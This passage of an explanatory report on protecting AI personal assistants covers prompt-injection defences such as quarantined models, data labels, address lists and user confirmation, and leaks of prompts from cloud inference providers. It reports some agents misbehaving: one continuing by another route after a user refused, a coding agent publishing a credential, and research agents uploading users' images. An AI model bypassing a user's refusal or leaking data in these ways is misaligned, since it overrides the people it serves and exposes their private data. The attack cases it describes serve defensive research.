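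Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a version of this to product reviews. A separate model reads each review and fills in a form with fixed categories, such as price and ease of use, and the system combines the forms. A hostile review can't change how the system reads reviews of other products. It can still make one product look good, but so could an ordinary favourable review.

The quarantined model can still leak any private data that the program gives it, so the program should give it as little of it as possible. If the model drafts a reply to a hostile email, for example, it might hide sensitive details in invisible characters. A model that reads product pages can report the largest arm that each cuff fits, and a line of ordinary code can compare that number with the woman's arm measurement, 36 cm, without showing her measurement to the model.

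For some tasks, this separation does not make the agent less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Injections diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the site and model. When the system hid other users' posts from the planning model, no injection succeeded. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before, and usually more, because hostile text no longer distracted it. However, the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which, unlike choosing a monitor, do not require the agent to use what strangers have written.

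### Labelling data by origin

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two models with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from a text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and attaches labels to the value that model returns. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the designer's rules.

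Kolluri and colleagues explain how such labels combine. If the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ counts as trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ do. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the sets of people who may read $x$ and $y$, the permitted readers of $z$ are

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y.$$

Suppose only the woman and her clinic may read the note about her arm, while anyone may read a product page. A value computed from both inherits the page's untrusted status and the note's restriction to those two readers. If the designer's rule is that data may go only to its permitted readers, the interpreter will not send this value to the reviewer's website, even if the review has completely deceived the quarantined model.

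The rules also block many legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without the rules, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Kolluri and colleagues compared their system, Prudentia, with its predecessor, FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data.

| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% |
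| CaMeL, rules on | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% |
| Randori, rules on | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% |
| Agent that must ask before every consequential action | AgentDojo, o3-mini | 24.3% |
| FIDES, rules on | AgentDojo, o3-mini | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, rules on | AgentDojo, o3-mini | 59.1% |

The 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points because there were only 16 banking tasks. But TypeGuard, a similar system, lost about as much on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, completing 15 of 21 without its rules and 8 with them. Current models would probably complete more tasks than o3-mini, which is an old model.

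The benefit of CaMeL's rules looks small in the same experiment. Across the two models Garby and colleagues tested, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules off, and none of 588 with them on. On these figures, the designer gives up almost half of the completed tasks to stop the roughly 1% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. However, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that nearly all benchmark attacks are fixed texts built with simple methods. Someone who knew that the assistant used CaMeL would focus on attacks that fit inside an honest plan. The rules are meant to stop those attacks, but these tests contain hardly any of them.

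The newer systems recover much of the loss. Randori's planner can "endorse" untrusted data, which means approving a particular use of the data before the agent has read any of it. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Prudentia tells its planner the rules so that the planner can look for a way to complete the task without breaking them. Labels may still be practical for a designer who tried CaMeL and found it too restrictive.

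### Where the labels stop working

All these systems trust their tools. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning, and the planner trusts the tools' descriptions, so the poisoned parcel tracker could get its instruction into the plan itself. The interpreter also can't track data once it enters a tool, so it would have missed the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent to its developer.

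The interpreter may contain mistakes too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. A program could use this to reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. That reveals little by itself, but the software around CaMeL reruns failed programs without tracking what each failure discloses, so repeated runs could reveal the whole secret. An attacker would still need the planner to write a suitable program. Garby and colleagues avoid this class of error by building Randori on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs.

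Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL but had no rules on data flows. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the records, which contained an injection, and the second put a summary of them into its message to the third. The third agent treated that whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the injection and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

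In a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the agents also sent instructions and data through separate channels. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it may understate the danger from someone who deliberately targets this gap. Separate channels reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly with the strongest models. The woman's assistant would need separate channels if it handed her purchase to a specialised shopping agent.

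### Limiting the outgoing addresses

A designer can also give the assistant a list of permitted addresses and have ordinary software refuse every other connection. Even a deceived model then can't contact a server that isn't on the list. This would have stopped both the review that asked for medical details and the attack on Tabstack. The check doesn't have to interpret the plan or the data, so less can go wrong with it.

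But an attacker can receive data at an address on the list. If the assistant may contact a mail service, it can send mail to anybody unless the list also covers recipients. A shop that forwards buyers' messages to independent sellers creates the same problem. The list also doesn't cover links that the woman clicks in her own browser.

A short list of allowed sites is hard to combine with shopping, because the assistant has to read pages on sites that aren't on it, and even a request for a page can carry data in its address. The designer can separate browsing from buying. A process that holds no private data may visit any website, while the process that holds the health note and the card may contact only the chosen shop. If the best price is at a shop that isn't on the list, the woman has to approve the new address or pay more elsewhere.

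### Permissions for a single task

An assistant doesn't need access to every record for every task. To buy a monitor, for example, it needs only a few records and permission to spend a limited sum at one shop. Software can grant these permissions when the task begins and withdraw them when it ends. A product review containing hostile instructions then can't make the assistant search the rest of the mailbox or unlock the front door.

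Permission checks don't stop attacks that use only the granted permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The assistant is allowed to read the health note and to send the shop a delivery message, but it shouldn't include the note's contents in the message. Labels on data can express this restriction, unlike a list of permitted actions.

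It is also unclear who should decide on the permissions. To study how people make such decisions, Wu and colleagues had 205 US participants each answer 20 requests for data from an imagined personal assistant. Five of the requests included data that the task didn't need. The researchers warned participants throughout that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much. Participants still shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

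Wu and colleagues then built a program that predicts a user's decisions from her past answers and those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but limiting it to those requests would leave the user to decide the rest. Over all requests, it would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused.

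The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because approving every request would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any history of the user's decisions, the predictor was right slightly less often than that, at 66.9%. The test also included only "always share" and "never share" answers, which were fewer than half of the total, and left out those where participants wanted the assistant to ask again. Even an accurate predictor would reproduce people's tendency to share too much. It could reduce the number of questions about harmless data, such as music preferences, but it shouldn't decide whether a shop gets a user's diagnosis.

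Users could also write general rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies this with people who have no professional software background, and organises the rules around consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. The woman would probably find it easier to state a spending limit than to judge a request to call a particular tool.

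### Asking the user to confirm

If the assistant must get the user's approval before every consequential action, a deceived model can't complete a purchase or send an email by itself. This protection works only if the user checks each request carefully, and there is plenty of evidence that people eventually stop doing so.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. People don't report the incidents that a careful user prevented, so these numbers don't measure how often review works.

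*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit and shouldn't be taken as growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they relied heavily on repeated prompts, and that often the only alternative was an automatic review by a language model, over which users had little or no control.

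Even an attentive user may miss an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them, and other work in which the agent carried out a different action from the one the user approved. Ordinary software should therefore generate the confirmation screen from the order that will be placed. If the deceived model writes the screen, the user may approve a description that doesn't match the purchase.

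Labels can make confirmation more useful by reducing the number of questions. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in the tasks it completed. FIDES, which asked only when an action broke a rule, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document once. If an email lists ten errands, the user can approve the email instead of each errand, but if she reads it carelessly, its author can get all ten carried out. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals without testing any on real users, and assumed that a person would stop every malicious action.

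### Workflows built in advance

Plans written in a few seconds can contain mistakes that nobody has time to find. Geambasu and colleagues at Google propose that assistants should mostly choose from a shared store of finished workflows. A team of AI agents would design each workflow, attack it, test it and release it in stages. This would take longer than an immediate answer, but many users could reuse each workflow, since requests such as booking a hotel or moving money to savings are common.

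If a user asks her assistant to book the place that Bob recommended, a quick plan might be to search the inbox for "Bob" and book whatever turns up, even if it came from the wrong Bob. Alternatively, a model could examine each incoming email, and the mail program could display a booking button next to any email in which the model recognises a recommendation on a trusted booking site. The user then clicks the button next to the email she means. If hostile text deceives the model, the worst result should be a misplaced button, although the model could still extract the wrong dates.

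The proposal doesn't include measurements of how much safer such workflows would be or how many requests they could cover. It also adds the store to the trusted computing base, so an attacker who altered a popular workflow would reach everyone who used it. Still, buying a monitor is a good candidate for such a workflow because many patients need one, the relevant facts are few, and a developer could work out once which of them the shop should receive.

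### The monitor order under attack

Suppose the woman's assistant combines most of these protections. The planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, which the designer has checked, and writes a program. The program gets the deadline from the clinic's mail, her absences from the calendar and her arm measurement from the note. It then opens the product pages, including the one with the hostile review.

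A quarantined model reads each page and fills in a form with the price, the cuff's range, the delivery date and whether the monitor has passed clinical validation. We assume the review deceives this model completely.

| What the review's author wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| An extra step that opens an outside page | Fails: the plan is fixed, and the deceived model has no tools |
| The woman's diagnosis and arm measurement | Fails: the program never gave them to this model |
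| An instruction that reaches the planning model | Fails: the form accepts only numbers, dates, and yes or no |
| The health note in the shop's order form | Fails: the note's label doesn't permit the shop to read it |
| A connection to the author's own server | Fails: the process that holds private data can contact only the shop |
| A more favourable entry for one monitor | Succeeds |

The program removes the monitors that arrive too late or whose cuffs are too small, and picks the cheapest validated one. The labels mark this choice as dependent on the private note about the woman's arm and on untrusted web pages, so strict rules bar the program from sending it to the shop even if everyone is honest. The rules have some justification, because an order for a large cuff reveals something about the buyer's arm. But without an exception, she can't buy a monitor.

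The assistant therefore asks for her approval once. The screen shows the monitor, the price, the cuff's range, the delivery date and the address, with the source of each fact. By approving, she lets the shop learn which monitor she wants and accepts the facts from the web pages as good enough to act on.

### A false fact in the right format

Suppose a seller uses no injection but falsely writes that a 32 cm cuff fits arms up to 42 cm. The quarantined model correctly extracts the number 42, and the program keeps the monitor on the list. If the monitor is the cheapest, the assistant recommends it and the woman approves it, so she ends up with a cuff that is too small even though every check worked as designed.

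Garby and colleagues call this the "semantic limit" of defences that control data flows. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited it. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked. To stop the attack, it would have had to recognise from the text's meaning that something was wrong. CaMeL's developers reported the same case in their tests and placed it outside their threat model.

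Labels could prevent the false number from affecting the purchase, but only by keeping all untrusted text out of the decision. The assistant would then have to ignore honest sellers' figures too, and could no longer compare products. Randori shows this loss of usefulness on a small scale. When Garby and colleagues removed its ability to endorse untrusted data, it completed 62.5% of the banking tasks with one model, down from 75%, and 54.2% with another, down from 64.6%.

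A designer can still restrict which sources may supply each fact. Besides checking clinical validation against an independent list, the program could take the cuff's range only from the manufacturer's manual, so that neither a reviewer nor a reseller could change it. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if the model has been deceived, but it can't verify that the list is up to date or that the manufacturer measured the cuff honestly.

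## What does a cloud server learn, and is it merely curious?

The limits on the monitor order keep the woman's diagnosis from the reviewer and the shop, but not from the company that runs the planning model, because the assistant deliberately sends that company her request and often her records. Researchers often assume that such a server is honest-but-curious, as Shen and colleagues do for the remote model that receives phone screenshots.

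### What the assumption grants

In cryptography, an honest-but-curious server follows the agreed protocol exactly, so it may not alter an answer. Its view is every message it receives and everything it computes while following the protocol. The server may store this view indefinitely and calculate anything from it, but may not pass it to anyone else. A protocol is secure against such a server if the view reveals nothing beyond what the server was meant to learn.

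A cloud server that runs the model normally sees the whole prompt in readable form, so assuming that the server is merely curious gives the woman no privacy from the provider. Under this assumption, she does get a genuine answer from the model and her records go no further, but only because the designer has assumed both.

A designer who relies on zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, is assuming a more trustworthy server than a curious one. A curious server keeps whatever it can, and the customer can't inspect the server to check whether data was kept.

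Three other kinds of server are worse than curious. A breached server is run by an honest company, but an intruder reads or changes the data passing through it. The operator of a compelled server has to hand over data, or start keeping it, because a court or an investigator orders it to. The operator of the third kind stores, forwards or uses data against its own published policy, either deliberately or through a mistake it hasn't noticed.

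Suppose the woman's assistant sends the model her request together with extracts from her records. Each adversary then learns something different.

| | Curious provider | Intruder on its server | Court or investigator | Company that receives the request against the provider's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, clinic's mail, calendar, arm measurement | Everything the assistant sends | Whatever passes during the break-in, plus stored copies | Stored copies | Everything the provider forwards |
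| Time of each request | Yes | For the stolen requests | If the provider logged it | Yes |
| Her identity | Account name, payment details, network address | From the text, or from account records if the intruder reaches them | Account records | Usually only from the text |
| Links between her requests | All requests on her account | Those in the stolen data | All stored requests on her account | Those it can match by their content |

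The text alone will often identify her, since the clinic's mail probably opens with her name. Her calendar shows that nobody will be home on the 9th and 10th. The links between requests may be the most sensitive information. An order for one monitor suggests a health problem, but a question in June about a drug's side effects and another in August about life insurance reveal much more when they come from the same account.

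### Two million baited prompts

The best evidence on what happens to prompts in the cloud is *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), dated 19 November 2026. It describes an experiment by the security firm Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing bait to AI services and watched for anyone who took it.

Many of these services are inference providers, companies that run models on their own machines for other businesses. Developers often reach them through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which takes a developer's requests through one connection and sends each to one of many providers.

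According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, every prompt contained a web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. None of these existed anywhere else. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that some of the bait was links to private code repositories.

Moore put each secret into a single request to a single provider, so the first visit to an address or the first login with a key pointed to one prompt, one model and one route. If he had put the same key into a thousand prompts, its use would have shown only that at least one of them had leaked.

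But a route can include several companies, and the secret doesn't show which of them leaked it. Moore narrowed this down by comparing routes, for example by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the bait. If secrets leak on every route that ends at one company's servers, and never when another company runs the same model, the first company is the likely source.

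The method detects only people and programs that act on what they read. Someone who copied a prompt and ignored the bait would have left no trace, so the experiment gives only a minimum for how often prompts were copied. The theft of a health note would usually go undetected, because the note contains nothing for the thief to log in to.

### Three breached providers

Moore found signs that intruders had copied requests at at least three providers. None of the providers knew until his team told them, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In the worst case, an intruder copied every test request sent to one provider during a few short windows, including about 200 AWS keys. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves tried some keys within hours and then used them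 for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They searched for stored files and passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could return.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore infers that the intruder was copying traffic at the entrance to the provider's systems. Zero data retention can't help there, because it governs what the provider stores afterwards. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Moore had marked for zero retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the conclusion that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

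Still, a provider that really deletes its data limits the loss to whatever passes through while the intruder is there. Stored logs can expose earlier activity too. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, a maker of popular chatbot and image apps, which exposed 116 GB of logs in 2025. Anyone who found it could read two to seven days of users' prompts. The logs also contained login tokens that an attacker could use to take over accounts and read their full chat histories.

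Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the bait. This is an inference, but it would be odd for a thief copying everything to take only the fakes. The thieves wanted keys they could use immediately, but any copy of the woman's request would still contain her diagnosis.

### Resellers who keep a log

Some leaks required no break-in. In one inference marketplace, each request goes to the lowest-priced reseller, who can read and keep customers' prompts by switching on ordinary logging. anoni.net reports that the sellers Moore traced tried the stolen logins on his test servers one at a time and looked like individuals on home internet connections. Dragos has not named the marketplace or connected it to OpenRouter.

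These resellers fit the definition of curious until they use what they have read. The marketplace's software gave them access to the text while working as intended. A stranger who offered a low price could read the woman's clinic mail in the same way, and she would never learn that he was involved in her purchase.

### Links opened despite zero retention

Moore also found that a Chinese AI company's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Those prompts may have travelled by different routes, so the higher share doesn't show that marking a prompt made the systems more likely to open the addresses in it, but it would be hard to explain if the setting had worked.

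Dragos' post didn't name the company, but a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, later identified it as MiniMax, citing Moore. Links sent through different providers were repeatedly opened from a connection in Singapore two to three days after the request. This happened only when a provider forwarded requests to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves.

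MiniMax answered on 24 November that its security system had collected links from messages that reached it through other services, stored them, and opened some automatically to check for threats. The company said it had kept no full conversations, had deleted the stored links and stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that third parties received conversations or answers. Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, found this account consistent with its own investigation, in which it had determined that the activity took place after it forwarded the prompts.

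Automatic link checking is a plausible explanation for most of the visits, since it is a common security measure and one connection opened the links repeatedly. It doesn't explain two findings, neither of which MiniMax's statement addressed. One secret link appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging platform, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. After the link-opening appeared to stop on 22 October, someone tried to download private code that MiniMax requests had mentioned. Nobody has established who this was or whether they got any code.

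Even by its own account, MiniMax stored parts of requests whose senders had asked for zero retention. Links can be sensitive, too. If the clinic's mail contains a private link for confirming or cancelling the appointment, a scanner that opens it three days later may retrieve the woman's details from the page. On a badly built site, opening the link might even cancel the appointment.

Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. The link in the Feishu chat suggests that a server's location does not reliably indicate who reads the data sent to it.

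### What the providers admitted

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some endpoints lost the status only as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Moore's method to run such tests continuously.

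Its announcement links to disclosures by three providers: Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* describes these as the three OpenRouter removed, but OpenRouter has not named the ones it removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that nothing connects the disclosures to the removals. The disclosures are more useful as examples of how data gets out.

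| Provider | What it disclosed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Prompts mainly from four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

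*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) traces the first leak to a credential that an AI coding agent published in one of Together AI's public code repositories. The credential gave access to the private store where the company kept the samples, which it had collected for software testing. The stolen samples included five of the researchers' decoys.

A careful developer could have chosen Novita to keep requests away from MiniMax's servers, but for more than five months some requests went there anyway. Novita broke its promise by mistake, and its customers had no way to notice.

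### How the risk grows with each company

Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop". Every company after that sees the full prompt and response, and has whatever obligations the company before it arranged. In an excerpt from its privacy policy published by ConductAtlas, OpenRouter says it does not control how the models it connects to handle users' data.

Suppose the woman's assistant comes from a small developer who buys access through an aggregator, which passes her request to a reseller, which uses a hosting company. If each of the four has a 2% chance of leaking her data in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

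$$1-(1-0.02)^4 \approx 0.078,$$

or about 8%. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rates. Independence matters less here than it did for a hundred hostile web pages. However the four risks are related, the chance of at least one leak can't fall below 2% or rise above 8%.

Unequal risks change the result much more. If the reseller has a 20% risk and each of the other three companies has a 1% risk, the total is about 22%. Removing those three would lower the total only to 20%, but replacing the reseller with a fourth company at 1% would lower it to about 4%. A designer should therefore look for the riskiest company in the chain before considering how many companies there are.

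That may be impossible. Moore's team used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes through AI services, and hundreds of those routes included a system the team could not identify. Developers who use OpenRouter can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, but the exclusion is off by default. The woman sees none of this because her assistant's developer makes the choice for her.

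### Large providers used directly

The study does not show that someone who deals directly with a large model developer faces the same risk. The three breaches were at hosting providers, and a direct customer avoids the risk from resellers. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Dragos considers a direct connection to a major provider the least exposed option, but warns that the provider may share data by agreement or suffer a breach.

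The study doesn't show that large providers are safe either. It would have missed anyone who read the data without leaving a trace, and Moore's tests also recorded large US providers returning to open links after a request. These visits may have been harmless security checks, but a customer can't tell whether they were that or curiosity. A direct contract can also involve other companies. In November 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, and obtained information about some of OpenAI's business customers, but no chats. A leak like this would reveal that the woman has an account but nothing about her blood pressure.

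According to The National, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using for research had uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. That is very few for a service of ChatGPT's size. The agents must have had access to the images, so the images had presumably been moved from the chat service into a research environment. No intruder took them, no court demanded them, and there is no sign that any employee wanted them published, so a threat model based only on the provider's intentions would have missed this leak.

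### The server under a court order

A large provider is also the obvious target for a court order. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

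These users' conversations about illness, debt and divorce stayed on file because of a copyright dispute between a newspaper and a software company. No one had to suspect the users of anything. If the woman had used ChatGPT that summer to prepare for her appointment and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have had its copy.

Zero data retention did better here than in Moore's experiment. OpenAI said that the order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because the company had no logs of their requests to preserve. A provider that honors such an agreement has no past records to hand over, but the agreement gives less protection against an order to start recording a particular person's requests.

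It is easier to legally demand stored files than requests that a server doesn't keep. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenRouter's terms, OpenRouter keeps files uploaded through its file service until the user deletes them or closes the account, and its staff may open them to respond to legal process. If an assistant uploads the clinic's letter once to save time later, it creates a record that a court can demand.

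### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone without access to the server may still learn what a conversation is about. Many assistants send their answers a word or so at a time, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece of data or when it arrives.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used these sizes to work out the length of each token in an answer, then trained a language model to guess sentences that fitted the sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Sending several tokens together, or padding them to hide their lengths, weakens this attack.

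*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes a later attack that needed less detail. The researchers trained programs to recognise a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted data. They tested 28 models. In a scenario with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, the programs could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations for many models without a false alarm. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, responded by adding random text of varying length to the data they send. The paper found that such measures reduce the leak but do not eliminate it.

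An observer in the woman's café could in principle train a program to recognize questions about blood pressure from her encrypted traffic. It would probably work less well on her assistant than on a chatbot, because the experiment used short questions on one subject, while an agent's traffic mixes plans, product pages and order forms. The addresses her laptop contacts remain visible despite encryption, and they reveal nearly as much with no effort. Designers should ask their provider for padding, but this traffic leaks much less than a reseller that keeps a log.

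### Is "curious" too weak?

The assumption that a server is merely curious does not hold for an assistant whose requests pass through aggregators and resellers. Under that assumption, records go no further than the server, but Moore's bait went further in several independent ways within five months. Dragos sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but Together AI and Phala have both confirmed that outsiders got in. The evidence against the assumption is thinner for a large provider used directly. A designer using one can start by assuming a curious server, but has to add court orders and occasional accidental leaks.

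Researchers have good reason to keep the assumption. It is precise enough for proofs, and some protections designed for a curious server also work against the other three. When Shen and colleagues' filter masks part of a screenshot before it leaves the phone, no intruder can steal that part from the server and no court can demand it from the provider. The same is true of the woman's arm measurement if a line of code on her laptop compares it with the cuff sizes. Unless a technical barrier keeps the server from reading what it processes, the designer should assume that strangers may eventually read anything the assistant sends, and should treat zero retention as a way to reduce the damage.

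An intruder who controls the server could also change the model's answers, for example by replacing the recommended monitor with another. An honest-but-curious server, by definition, never does this. Moore's experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because bait can reveal that someone read a prompt but not that someone altered the reply. The checks outside the model would still stop a changed answer from sending the health note to a stranger, but they would let through a bad recommendation that met all the woman's stated requirements.

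## Can a server be kept from reading what it processes?

A designer has four practical ways to put a technical barrier between the woman's records and the company that runs the model. The assistant can run the model on her own laptop, or send the company less data. It can encrypt the stored copies so that only her devices can open them. It can also send her records only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents should be unreadable to the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the laptop would check an attestation, a record, signed by the hardware, of the software it is running. Computing on the records without decrypting them would be better still, but it is too slow for now.

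| Remedy | What the server still sees | What the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | Nothing from the prompt | Her device and the model file | A weaker model |
| Sending less | What the task needs, and her account | The software that decides what to remove | Some failed tasks, some delay |
| End-to-end encrypted storage and sync | Size and timing of stored data | Her devices and the encryption software | Lost keys mean lost data |
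| Attested TEE | Size and timing of requests, if the protection holds | The chip maker, the software inside, and anyone who can touch the machine | Careful checking of software and hardware |
| Computing on encrypted data | Size and timing of requests | The encryption method and software | Answers thousands of times slower, or worse |

### Why encrypted storage is not enough

With end-to-end encryption, an intruder who copies everything on the sync server, or a court that demands the data, gets unreadable files. But the company can't read a user's files either, so it can't recover them if the user loses all their keys.

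This protection doesn't help when a cloud model has to answer a question about the clinic's mail. The model computes its answer from the text, so the laptop has to decrypt the mail and put the relevant part into the prompt. The connection to the provider is also encrypted, but the provider holds a key and can decrypt the prompt. A company can therefore truthfully advertise end-to-end encrypted sync even if its assistant routinely sends readable extracts from the same records to the model provider.

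Fully homomorphic encryption would keep the server from reading the prompt or the answer. The laptop would send an encrypted prompt $E(x)$, the server would compute the encrypted answer $E(f(x))$ without the key, and the laptop would decrypt it. But a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, and each one becomes a much larger calculation on encrypted data. This typically makes the model thousands of times slower or more. At a slowdown of 10,000, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 14 hours, and a task that needs 30 such answers would take more than two weeks.

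### The model on the laptop

A model on the woman's own laptop removes the provider from the threat model, though not the search service or the shop.

Memory limits which models she can use. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). The model uses only 13 billion of them at a time, but at four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the whole model needs about 142 GB, more than almost any laptop has. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 GB in the same format and fits easily.

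Smaller models can be much worse at an assistant's work, as they were in Liu's simulated bookings and purchases. They do better on simpler tasks. GUI-Owl-7B, which operates a phone from screenshots, completed 77 of 116 ordinary tasks in Android apps when Shen and colleagues ran it without privacy protection. Neither result includes the best cloud models of late 2026, so the full gap could be larger. Open-weight models also tend to be easier to manipulate with prompt injection, according to Gray Swan's tracker.

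A designer can divide the work between two models. A small model on the laptop reads the mail and the health note, while a cloud model compares product pages and never receives the woman's records. Software on the laptop still has to select what goes into the request to the cloud model.

### CAPED and the cost of hiding things

Shen and colleagues built CAPED to make this decision for screenshots. It is meant to run on the user's phone, between the screen and a remote agent.

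A small language model first reads the user's request and lists the apps and content the task needs. The model has to run locally because the request may name people or reveal the user's intentions. CAPED replaces those names with placeholders before the remote agent receives the task.

For each screenshot, CAPED then identifies the open app and applies a default for that kind of screen. For example, it shows everything in the settings, hides pictures in a gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a message list or a health app. It divides the screen into pieces of text, icons and images, and reveals a hidden piece only if it matches the task. It compares text by words and meaning, and uses a local vision model to check whether an image contains what the user asked for. The agent receives the screenshot with the remaining hidden pieces painted over.

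To measure leakage, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks. They gave each fact a weight $w_i$ from 1 (such as a shopping preference) to 3 (such as a health or financial matter). A separate language model examined all the screenshots from a run and identified the facts it could find. The leakage score is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ leaked and 0 otherwise. Facts that the task needed don't count. The averages include only runs in which the agent fully completed the task, so a method gets no credit for hiding so much that the agent fails.

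| Protection | Tasks completed | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 28 | 0.766 |
| Names and other identifying text replaced | 24 of 28 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 9 of 28 | 0.028 |
| CAPED without checks on individual items | 21 of 28 | 0.124 |
| Full CAPED | 25 of 28 | 0.268 |

Replacing names hardly helped, because most of the private facts were in pictures, recommendations and message previews. Full CAPED reduced leakage by about two-thirds without making the agent fail more often.

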